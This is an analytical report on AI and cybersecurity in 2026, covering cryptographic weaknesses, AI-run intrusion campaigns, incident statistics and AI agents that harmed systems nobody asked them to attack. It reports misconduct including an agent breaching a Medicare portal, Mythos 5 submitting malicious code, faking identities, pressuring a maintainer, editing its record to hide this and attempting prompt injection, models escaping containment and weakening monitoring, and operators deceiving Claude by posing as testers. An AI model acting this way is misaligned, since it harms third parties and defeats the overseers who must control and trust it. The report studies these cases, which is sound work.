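Garrett tries to narrow the range by looking at what Chrome accepts. The browser will soon reject P-256 for certificates that vouch for other certificates, where a forgery could let an attacker impersonate any website, but will still accept 2,048-bit RSA there. That suggests P-256 is now weaker than 2,048-bit RSA, which would mean an attack takes at most 1/65,000 of the work NIST assumed. For a single site's certificate, Chrome will still accept P-256 but not 1,024-bit RSA, so P-256 may be stronger than 1,024-bit RSA. These limits are loose, because Google may be allowing for better attacks in future, and they leave a range of two weeks to 160 million years.

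Other experts disagree about how worried to be. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that RSA was affected as well. The former NSA official Rob Joyce thought people were reading too much into the warnings. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects these statements and points out that NIST's statement of confidence appears to cover only the lattice papers. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. This is weak reassurance, because outsiders would not expect to see such evidence while the methods are secret.

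It is also unclear whether the research continues. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said the NSA was considering sweeping limits on AI companies. Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the agency had already shut the work down. But Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) says the NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause. OpenAI itself has told its researchers to avoid cryptography, but Schneier expects this to help for only a few months, until openly available models catch up.

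### Is the replacement safer?

Schneier was at first surprised by the NSA's advice. Cryptographers have studied the post-quantum methods for much less time than RSA or elliptic curves, so one might expect AI to find more weaknesses in them. SIKE is a good reason for that worry. Valsorda draws the opposite conclusion from the lattice papers, which show that AI companies have been attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that the best attack they have published is completely impractical. This is encouraging, but a few months of searching by two or three companies can't replace decades of study. Hybrids are a sensible response to both arguments. The NSA had long advised against them, but its new guidance allows a common one that pairs ML-KEM with a 256-bit curve.

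Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade, as large as the Year 2000 repairs but without the years of planning and testing, could take important systems down. CrowdStrike's faulty update showed how an update can do this. Valsorda puts the switch to new encryption ahead of all other cryptographic work, but allows that flaws letting strangers run code on a server might matter more.

Some keys are stored in hardware, so changing the encryption can mean replacing the machine. Many computers keep the key that proves their identity in a TPM, a security chip designed never to release it. Garrett writes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. Owners who use P-256 can switch to RSA, which is much slower at signing, or buy new machines during a memory shortage. If the unpublished attack is practical, AI has in effect exposed a flaw in millions of these chips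 without examining the chips themselves.

How new this risk is depends on facts that are still secret. The weaknesses were always there, and people can find such weaknesses without AI, as they did in SIKE. But mathematicians have studied elliptic-curve cryptography since 1985 without publishing a comparable attack on well-chosen curves, so AI probably brought the discovery forward by years, unless the NSA or another agency already knew. A large loss of strength in P-256 would also clearly break a trend, since the best published attack on such curves has hardly improved in decades. The lattice attack breaks a trend in theory, but no defence has failed because of it.

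AI has also made attackers less dependent on the small number of people who can do original work in this field. For now, that applies only to attackers with the strongest models, and an attack may also need a great deal of computing power. The resulting harms, such as reading messages and forging signatures, are old. The strongest case for a new risk is that a method protecting most of the internet could become inadequate everywhere at once.

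Owners of old TPMs can't yet tell which side of that threshold they are on. Garrett estimates that physically extracting a key from such a chip costs at most tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a weak key in the chip is still safer than a strong one on a disk, and owners don't need to hurry to replace the machine.

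## Attacks in the real world

Tests on simulated networks show what AI models can do, but not how often attackers use AI against real networks or whether it lets them achieve anything they could not have achieved without it. Evidence on those questions is more limited, because attackers hide their methods and victims rarely publish details. Most of it comes from AI companies and security firms, which see only their own users or customers.

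### The campaign Anthropic reported in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, a tool that lets the company's Claude models run programs, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of breaches.

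The human operators chose the targets. They had built a framework that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or trying a stolen password, and handed the jobs to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself. The operators told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences, and the deception lasted long enough for them to launch the campaign.

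In one example, Claude scanned a target and found a flaw that let an outsider send requests through the victim's own server. It wrote an exploit and checked that it worked. A person reviewed the findings and approved the attack. Claude then used the exploit and explored the victim's internal systems. Claude's work took 1 to 4 hours, and the person's took 2 to 10 minutes. In another example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, created a hidden account for later use, copied the data and sorted it by its value to a spy. A person spent 5 to 20 minutes approving what to take.

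Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. This figure measures the amount of work, not its importance, since the remaining 10 to 20% includes the decisions about whom to attack, when to move from scanning to breaking in, and what to steal. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers these false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

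The tools were mostly free programs that professional testers use every day. The group's own programming went into connecting them to the model.

Critics complained that Anthropic had left out details that security firms normally publish after an investigation, such as the internet addresses the attackers used and digital fingerprints of their files. Defenders search their own networks for these, and outsiders can use them to check the account. Anthropic also named no victims. It based its argument for autonomy partly on the operation's pace, which peaked at several requests a second. No person types that fast, but an ordinary script can match it, so the pace alone doesn't show that a model was making the decisions.

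Because of these gaps, readers have only Anthropic's word for the figure of 80 to 90%. The gaps give less reason to doubt that the campaign took place. Anthropic had records of what the operators asked and what Claude did, and it had little to gain from inventing a case in which its own safeguards failed, even if it had some interest in making the case sound important.

### AI agents inside intrusions in 2026

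A year later, investigators had more detail about a larger operation. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the ARTEX campaign, which prompted the Canadian warnings about old techniques being used at a new scale. ARTEX is free penetration-testing software in which a main agent coordinates other agents that plan and carry out the work. The group, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, ran it on the Chinese model DeepSeek and a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

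The server that controlled the agents intermittently exposed the attackers' tools, lists of targets and transcripts of what the agents had done, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). CrowdStrike recovered some of the transcripts, which are much better evidence of AI's role than a guess from the speed or style of an attack. But the attackers in this case, the best documented so far, were careless with their server, and more careful groups may be doing the same thing undetected.

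In the 11 days from 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. It broke deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and probably a third, and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East. One part of the operation targeted 19 US organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy.

How many of the 200 it breached is much less clear. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) puts the figure at about 140, based on CrowdStrike telling the reporter that about 70% of the targets were either confirmed victims or showed signs that gave the company "moderate confidence" of a successful intrusion. But CrowdStrike's own report confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine organisations. *ARTEX* (KIberblick, 2026) adds that at least twelve more faced scans for login details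 and password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts.

The confirmed share is under 5%, while the looser standard gives 70%. Both figures could accurately describe the same data, because an attacker who has a working password but has done nothing with it has compromised the organisation in one sense, yet may have taken nothing. The count of nine is safer for judging harm. Bot Mutiny notes that no government or victim had publicly confirmed any of the intrusions by early November.

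The clearest difference from earlier espionage was speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that over the past 15 years attackers working by hand had typically typed up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Nearly 40 times as many commands does not necessarily mean 40 times as many break-ins, because a person who knows the system may need one command where an agent tries fifty. A human operator still oversaw the agents, and the operator's ability to pursue many targets at once probably mattered more than the speed.

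Other cases suggest that Vapor Panda was not unusual. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes a campaign, made public three weeks earlier, in which an unidentified attacker took data from financial institutions. Microsoft linked a third group to ARTEX and to an attack on customers of the software supplier ConnectWise. The security company Deepwatch describes attacks on government systems and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. The operators used DeepSeek to plan and Claude Code to run the commands, so attackers were still able to use Anthropic's tool after it banned the accounts in the 2025 case.

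EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) summarises what Google and Mandiant found in cases from late August onwards. Attackers used ARTEX and two similar frameworks, PentAGI and CAIRN, to move through networks, exploit databases and prepare data for theft. Google and Mandiant compared this with attackers' earlier adoption of Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, which were made for penetration testers. By that comparison, AI agents are the latest professional security tool that attackers have adopted. The comparison fits how attackers got the frameworks, but Metasploit doesn't choose its next step, and CrowdStrike had identified four groups between May and August whose agents chose theirs.

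CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. The rise could reflect more attacks or investigators learning what to look for, and two months are too few to establish a trend. According to NTD's *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says*, the company had reported an 89% rise in 2025 in attacks by groups that use AI, and had concluded that AI mostly sped up existing techniques. Meyers said the Vapor Panda attacks also showed nothing new: "it's just doing it at a speed and scale that we're unaccustomed to."

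Most of these groups were capable and already breaking into ministries before they had AI. Vapor Panda had been active since 2021. CrowdStrike also warned that low-skilled hackers would probably become much more dangerous over the next 12 months (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). That is a forecast, but such a change may matter more than anything the experienced groups have done so far.

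### The October surge

Security companies call October 2026 "Black October". The PHP emergency, the Vapor Panda campaign and the largest cryptocurrency theft on record all happened that month, and some victims could not find anyone to help. On 29 October alone, the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first half of the year.

Reuters asked 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms what they had seen. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) carries the full text. Many of the firms reported rises of between 30% and 100%, which Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, shortened to a doubling. The individual answers vary far more than either summary suggests:

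| Firm | What it counted | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls for help from regular customers | Not stated | Fivefold increase |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | October 2025 | Tripled |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Not stated | Threefold increase |
| Cisco | Incidents | Average for 2026 | More than doubled |
| Kroll | Incidents | October 2025 | Up 72% |
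| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | October 2025 or a similar period | Up by about two-thirds |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | October 2025 | Up 60% |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | October 2025 | Up 41%, but severe cases level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | October 2025 | Up 27% |
| Sophos | Incidents | October 2025 | Flat, but billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents | October 2025 | Flat |

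Seven of these firms gave their own figures comparing October with the same month of 2025. The median increase was 41%, reported by Rapid7. If the three firms whose figures rose by about two-thirds used the same comparison, including them raises the median to a little over 60%. Either is a large increase for one year, but far less than a tripling.

All the answers can be true, because the firms have different customers and count different things. Huntress, for example, works mainly for small and medium-sized businesses, which are of little interest to a group that targets foreign ministries. An incident may be a confirmed theft of data at one firm and a suspicious login that software blocked at another. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told Reuters that lower-level intrusions were soaring but severe ones were not, and he was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders.

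Calls for help can also rise without any rise in break-ins. After the PHP flaws became public, customers rushed to ask the security company Armadin whether they were exposed. Its threat intelligence team spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which did not work (Sabin, 2026, *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*). Such requests add to responders' workload and to the count of calls for help, even when no break-in has occurred. Frightened customers are also more likely to look for intruders, and may find one who broke in months earlier.

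When response firms are full, the same victim can be counted several times. If four firms turn a victim away before a fifth accepts the case, that victim has made five requests. Rejections are especially misleading, because they start only when a firm runs out of room. Suppose a firm can take 20 cases a month. If the number of victims who call rises by a third, from 18 to 24, its rejections go from zero to four. Sygnia ran out of capacity that day, which is serious for the victims, but we can't use that to estimate how many more attacks there were.

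The number of cases can also understate the strain on incident responders. Sophos had no more incidents than a year earlier, yet it billed 23% more hours. Troy Bettencourt, who leads incident response at Palo Alto Networks, told Sabin that investigations one consultant could once handle now needed teams of five to 20. If victims have to wait while an intruder is still in their network, the loss per attack also rises. This is a threshold effect, like a maintainer's backlog, and it occurs whatever caused the extra cases.

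None of the figures separates attacks that used AI from attacks that didn't. Rapid7 described the increase it saw as part of a rise that had lasted all year. Ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, had also returned from their usual summer lull. Cisco's comparison with the 2026 average doesn't account for this seasonal pattern, though a comparison with the previous October does. EconoTimes concludes that the reports do not show that AI explains responders' workload. It cites Mandiant's investigations from 2025, in which human mistakes and weaknesses in organisations' systems still led to most successful intrusions, but those investigations ended long before October.

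Still, the rise that month was probably at least partly real. Changed definitions alone are unlikely to explain why so many firms in the United States, Israel, Europe and Japan reported sharp rises at once, and several of them counted incidents rather than calls. AI is a plausible cause because the new frameworks were free and attackers were demonstrably using them, but the caseload figures don't establish that it caused the rise.

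Some attacks were still limited by how much work the attackers' people could handle. Sygnia's chief executive told Reuters that after one US company had agreed to pay a ransom, the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently."

### The Binance theft

On 29 October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames North Korea. According to Claims Journal's *North Koreans Seen as Likely Hackers in Massive Binance Heist* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on what the company had disclosed by then, the attackers apparently compromised a software engineer's laptop and moved from it into the systems that process withdrawals. There were also "additional points of breach" that Binance did not describe.

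Some security experts think North Korean hackers now use AI to study their targets and write convincing messages to them. They infer this from how complex and precise the recent attacks have been. The blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs made this argument in April, six months before the Binance theft. It said the hackers had moved from stealing the keys to cryptocurrency accounts to spending weeks manipulating complicated blockchain systems. TRM said AI might have helped, but so might other things, including meeting the targets in person.

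An attack's complexity is weak evidence that the attackers used AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group would produce a complex attack 60% of the time with AI and 40% of the time without it. If the chance that the group used AI was 50% before the attack, seeing a complex attack raises it only to 60%. North Korean hackers stole about $620 million in one theft in 2022 and $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, so they could clearly carry out very large thefts before the latest models existed.

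The claim that AI was used in the Binance theft became firmer as it spread. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told Yahoo Finance that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now", a remark about hacking in general. *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) presented this as blaming AI for the breach. The headline *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) states the use of AI as a fact, but the article's summary attributes it to what experts believe. At the Oxford Union, Zhao again spoke of AI helping attackers, according to *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026). He may know more than he has said, but he also has reason to blame new technology rather than an engineer's laptop for his exchange's $6.3 billion loss.

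There appears to be no direct public evidence that AI was used in the theft, such as recovered files or a model company's records. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to make such thefts worse soon, which is closer to what the evidence supports.

The loss was so large because one company held an enormous amount of money in a form that a thief can move in minutes. Brian Peretti, a former technology chief at the US Treasury, pointed out that banks at both ends of a transfer have checks designed to stop or trace suspicious payments. "I don't know how you can move $6 billion out of a bank," he told Bloomberg. The theft is an extreme case of loss per attack, one of the five factors, and AI has little to do with why that loss is so large for cryptocurrency.

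### What governments have confirmed

Officials have been more direct than Binance's investigators about AI's role in attacks, but have given less evidence that others can check. On 19 November the European Commission confirmed what its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called an "AI-generated cybercampaign", which it had detected on 22 October. *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the Commission took several applications offline as a precaution and had since restored most of them. *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the Commission had found no evidence of a data breach.

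In the statement as Cameron quotes it, Regnier did not say who the attacker was, how they had tried to get in, or what "AI-generated" meant. The term could mean that an agent ran the whole operation, or that a model wrote some emails that a person then sent. Arghire's term, "AI-assisted", is a weaker claim than the Commission's. The disruption officials confirmed came from switching the applications off, as in the PHP emergency. The campaign became public the day after PHP's patches came out, but Regnier did not connect the two.

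The Canadian government has said that AI attacks hit its digital infrastructure, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November used AI. Kobie reports both statements in a single sentence. The Canadian statement could describe either an hour-long website outage or stolen records. Canada's cyber security agency has given much more detail about ARTEX, but no public information links that framework to the attacks on the government's systems.

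Governments can have good reasons for saying so little, since a full account might show the attacker how investigators noticed the intrusion. They may hold evidence as good as CrowdStrike's transcripts. Until they release some of it, these cases show that three governments believe AI was involved, but add little to what is known about what the AI did.

Even when a case is well documented, people can disagree about whether it counts as an AI attack. An attacker who uses a published exploit for one of the PHP flaws may never have used an AI model, but AI found the flaw, and the exploit might not exist otherwise. Another attacker may use a chatbot to correct the grammar of an email that would have worked anyway. The first attack depended much more on AI, even though only the second attacker used it.

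### Old methods at a new speed

In every case reported in enough detail to judge, the attackers got in by familiar methods. Vapor Panda sprayed passwords. The group in Anthropic's report used stolen credentials, ordinary scanning tools and a well-known type of flaw in web servers. The security executive Federico Charosky says North Korean hackers often approach engineers with fake job interviews and trick them into installing malicious code. Binance has not said whether they reached the laptop that way. A second login step, a careful employee or a promptly installed patch would have blocked many of these attacks, whether a person or an AI carried them out.

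Many of the individual break-ins could therefore have happened without AI, and the evidence that AI has changed something is the number of them. If one operator can attack 200 organisations in 11 days, a ministry that was once too minor to justify a week of a spy's time now justifies a few minutes. In terms of the five factors, AI raises the rate of successful attacks per system, mainly because attackers have time to target more systems.

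Speed is a disadvantage for some attackers. NTD describes another Chinese group, Warp Panda, that stayed inside one victim's network for 22 months, from October 2023 to mid-2025. A watchful security team should find 1,500 commands an hour easier to spot than 40, so an intruder who wants to remain unnoticed for that long has little use for the faster rate. Agents could also work slowly, which would let one person run many quiet intrusions at the same time, and investigators would find those the hardest to count.

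Better data could separate AI's effect from other causes. Responders would have to agree on what counts as an incident, and report incidents per thousand customers instead of totals. If a firm's incidents rose by 41% while its customers grew by 25%, incidents per customer rose by only about 13%. Responders would also need to record how each intruder got in, how long they took to reach anything valuable, and any evidence that an AI agent was involved, with "unknown" as a permitted answer.

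The most useful comparison would be between Vapor Panda's breach rates before and after it had the ARTEX framework. KIberblick reports that the group probably used ARTEX to gain more access in less time, not to pursue a new mission. CrowdStrike has tracked the group for years and may know how many organisations the group breached in a typical month before it had ARTEX. If that number was one or two, nine confirmed breaches in 11 days would be strong evidence that AI removed a limit. If it was already close to nine, the agents mostly made the group more active.

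AI companies could provide another kind of evidence when they ban a group's accounts. If the group's attacks fall sharply until it finds another model, the group was relying on the banned model for something it could not easily replace. Anthropic had this opportunity in September 2025, but it could see only the group's use of Claude, and nobody has published what the group did next.

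## AI agents that cause harm with no attacker

Vapor Panda's agents attacked organisations that a person had chosen. In 2026, AI agents also broke into systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

In such an incident, the agent starts with a goal, such as finding a figure or solving a puzzle. It has broad access, for instance to the internet and a computer on which it can run programs. It meets an obstacle, such as a page that requires a password or a task with no permitted solution. A person might stop and ask what to do, but the agent looks for another way and takes an action that nobody requested and that affects somebody else's system.

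### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

The agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records or credentials, deleted data, or set up a way to return. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said the agent did not appear to have reached personal information.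 But *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

The slow disclosure may have been more dangerous than the break-in. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, but did not email the agency responsible for Medicare until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it the next day. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in, and anyone else who found it in that time could also have used it.

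This is the clearest case of harm from an ordinary task, because the agent's assignment had nothing to do with hacking. However, the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case is weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same.

### The AI Security Institute's test

In the AI Security Institute's July test, the agents were supposed to hack only inside a cyber range. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It left internet access on so the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.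 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The most serious attempt resembled the xz attack. One agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried prompt injection on other people's coding assistants and left public messages for agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind.

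The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. This agent did its work within days, whereas the xz attacker got much further but needed more than two years.

The test's design contributed to the behaviour. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet. But the institute also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

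During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. To test whether this mistake explained its behaviour, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation from just before the attack, editing the model's summary of its earlier work. Even after 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. But when the researchers asked it separately, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. When they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

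So confusion about the target can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model leans towards whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. They think training that favours finishing tasks may be the cause, but they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to confirm it. An operator can't rely on correct information alone to stop such an agent.

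### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline got limited internet access while doing an information-search task. It could reach a DNS resolver, which looks up the numerical addresses of websites. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the model used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

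OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

Sending questions to a chatbot did no known damage. The incident matters mainly because it happened after OpenAI had strengthened its controls. OpenAI made those changes in August, after thousands of its agents escaped their test environment and hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In October, OpenAI also reported two cases of agents weakening its safety monitoring.

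### The Morris worm and Knight Capital

Programs were causing harm their owners did not intend long before advanced AI. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that spread through known weaknesses in Unix computers and by guessing passwords. He wanted it to spread quietly, so it checked each machine for a running copy before settling there. Morris worried that administrators would block the worm by faking a running copy, so he made it ignore a positive result one time in seven. He had underestimated how often copies would reach the same machine, and they piled up until computers slowed down or stopped. A common estimate is that the worm infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time.

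Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. It had installed new trading software on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, and the missed server still contained that function. When customers' orders arrived, the server kept sending trades because the old code no longer registered that the orders had been filled. Staff then removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made the problem worse. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

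On the continuity view, the incidents of 2026 belong with these and with the CrowdStrike outage. People gave a program too much access and had no reliable way to stop it quickly. The people who received the 97 emails and OpenAI's message to the Medicare agency did not recognise them as warnings in time. The remedies are also old. They include closing unnecessary connections, limiting permissions and testing the off switch.

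The main reply is that the older programs followed fixed instructions. Morris had written every method his worm could use, so administrators could stop it by closing those routes. Knight's software could send millions of unwanted orders, but it could only trade. An agent chooses new steps when the first ones fail, and it can find flaws its operators don't know about.

In September, Anthropic described an incident in which an AI agent entered a real security company's database through a series of steps that nobody had planned. The agent, Mythos 5, was working on a security exercise that was supposed to be offline, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. It set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, which required an email address. It first tried to pay for a phone number to register one, and when that failed, it found an email provider that did not require a number.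 Fifteen systems installed the package, and the agent used credentials from one of them to enter the database.

Morris also intended his program to enter other people's computers, and misjudged only how it would spread. Knight is a closer precedent for the Medicare breach, since nobody at either company wanted an attack or a loss. But Knight's program did too much of the job it was built for, while the Medicare agent did something different in kind from the research it was assigned.

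The continuity view is stronger on prevention than on causes. Without internet access, the Mythos 5 agents could not have reached their real targets. But containment has to hold against agents that, unlike ordinary faulty programs, can look for flaws in it. Many test environments rely on the Linux kernel, in which OpenAI's agents found 948 exploitable flaws in October.

### How often it happens

Even a tiny chance of harm per task could matter if agents do enough tasks. If they did 100 million tasks a day and one in 10 million led to a break-in, there would be ten break-ins a day. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real rate.

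Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs in the institute's test. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, and found four incidents covering seven runs, or one run in 69 million. Neither figure is an estimate for ordinary use, because the institute's task was unusually difficult and its controls unusually loose, while in many of Anthropic's transcripts the model probably had no chance to reach a real system.

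Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The Medicare breach is a reason to be cautious about that claim, although it involved another company's model.

It is also unclear whether newer models do this less. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges, each with a permitted target, and counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise:

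| Model | Attempts to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
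| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did much better, while the rate rose with each successive OpenAI model. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is not very reassuring, because it mostly refrained when it predicted that the attack would be difficult. A more capable model that decided on the same basis might carry out the attack.

Both trends could be misleading. The newer Claude models more often suspected that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, and may have held back for that reason. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and might have been more careful if it had thought they were real.

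How often models act harmfully also depends heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's simulation of its own PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The rate for Mythos 5.1 was a hundred times its rate in the institute's scenarios.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published test results, reports that failure rates on a test of destructive actions fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Yet a later model, Mythos 5, did worst of the eight models in the institute's comparison. The two tests measured different things, so a low failure rate on one gives little assurance about the other.

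### How much damage it has done

No published case shows lasting damage to infrastructure. In the most destructive case Anthropic found in its search, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. The attack harmed the company, but there is no sign that it disrupted a service that many others depend on.

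The institute's case came closer to that, because the agent was trying to alter a public open-source project. UK AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. A maintainer with a backlog of hundreds of reports might have been less vigilant.

Other incidents may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to record the Medicare breach, and Anthropic found one of its four incidents only in August, seven months after it happened, because its first search missed the relevant transcripts. Both companies had detailed records to search. A business that runs an openly available model on its own machines may not keep such records, and the owner of the damaged system might reasonably assume a human attacker broke in.

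## Whether defenders gain in the long run, and what governments are doing

The flaws that AI found in 2026 were already in the software, and once users install a fix, attackers can't use that flaw against them. Defenders can also search new code for flaws before they release it, which attackers usually can't do. So AI tools could eventually clear the backlogs they caused in 2026, provided that there are few enough flaws to exhaust.

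### Sparse and dense flaws

Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, argued that whether the US government should report the flaws it knew about or keep them for spying depends on how many flaws there are. Dan Geer, a security researcher who wanted the government to buy up flaws and fix them all, asked whether flaws are "dense or sparse", according to OODA Loop.

If a program has 100 flaws, fixing 50 of them halves the supply and makes it harder for attackers to find one. If it has 10,000, 99.5% remain and attackers will hardly notice. Schneier thought flaws were plentiful, but that some were much easier to find than others. Attackers can only use the flaws they can find, so if today's models can find only 600 of the 10,000, fixing those 600 leaves attackers who rely on the same models with no flaws to exploit until a better model comes out.

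Developers also keep adding flaws. Suppose they add two a month by mistake, and each month the available tools find 1% of the flaws present, which the developers then fix. The number of flaws settles at 200, where additions and fixes balance, and each flaw survives for 100 months on average. If better tools find 10% a month, the number settles at 20 rather than zero, and each flaw survives for ten months on average. If AI then lets the developers write three times as much code with the same number of mistakes per line, the number of flaws rises to 60.

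Mozilla is optimistic about defenders' prospects. In April, it announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that it had fixed 271 Firefox flaws found by Mythos Preview, and predicted a world "where we can finally find them all". It argued that attackers used to benefit from flaws that only a patient expert could find, and that they lose this advantage once tools can find everything an expert can. Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, but it warned in a footnote that AI-written code might become too complex for people to understand. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can get patches to users quickly.

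### Whether both sides find the same flaws

Fixing a flaw takes away an attacker's exploit only if the exploit depends on that flaw. In 2017 RAND studied about 200 exploits from a private stockpile and estimated that outsiders discovered and published about 5.7% of the underlying flaws each year. At that rate, the owner of a stockpile would still have more than half of it after ten years. Also in 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated the rate at 15% to 20%, using more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and OpenSSL. Many people search such software and report what they find, so its flaws should be rediscovered more often than those in a secret stockpile.

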